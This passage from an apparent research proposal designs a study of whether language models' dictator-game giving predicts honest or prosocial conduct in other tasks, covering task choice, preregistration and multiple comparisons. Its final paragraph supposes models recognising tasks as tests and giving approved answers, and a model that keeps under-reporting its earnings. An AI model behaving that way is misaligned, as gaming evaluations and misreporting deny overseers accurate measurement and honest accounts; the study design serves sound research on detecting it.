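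Each model would play the dictator game in about 20 wordings, some disguised as everyday windfalls. It would also choose an amount for itself with nobody else involved, to check whether it tends to pick certain numbers regardless of the game. The other half of the study would contain perhaps six tasks in which behaving well means giving something up, such as reporting shared earnings honestly, protecting customers' data or telling a buyer about a defect. None of these tasks should involve dividing money, or the study would only show that behaviour in one split predicts behaviour in another.

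The researchers should choose these tasks before they see any splits. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, use experts' views to offer a guide to suitable settings for human studies. A similar panel of experts could judge which tasks a dictator's gift should and should not predict.

Researchers should also publish one main prediction in advance, for example that the average share given will correlate at 0.3 or higher with the average score on the six tasks. Otherwise, comparing each of the three kinds of split with each of the six tasks would produce 18 correlations. If none of the relationships were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 per cent level. Researchers should also state in advance what result would count against the prediction,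 such as a confidence interval entirely below 0.3.

Even a strong correlation could arise simply because more capable models recognise both kinds of task as tests and give the approved answer in each. The researchers could check this by comparing models of similar ability, and by training one model to give more in the dictator game. If that model then also reported its earnings more honestly, the two behaviours would seem to have a common source, but if it went on under-reporting, the training would have changed only how it plays the game.
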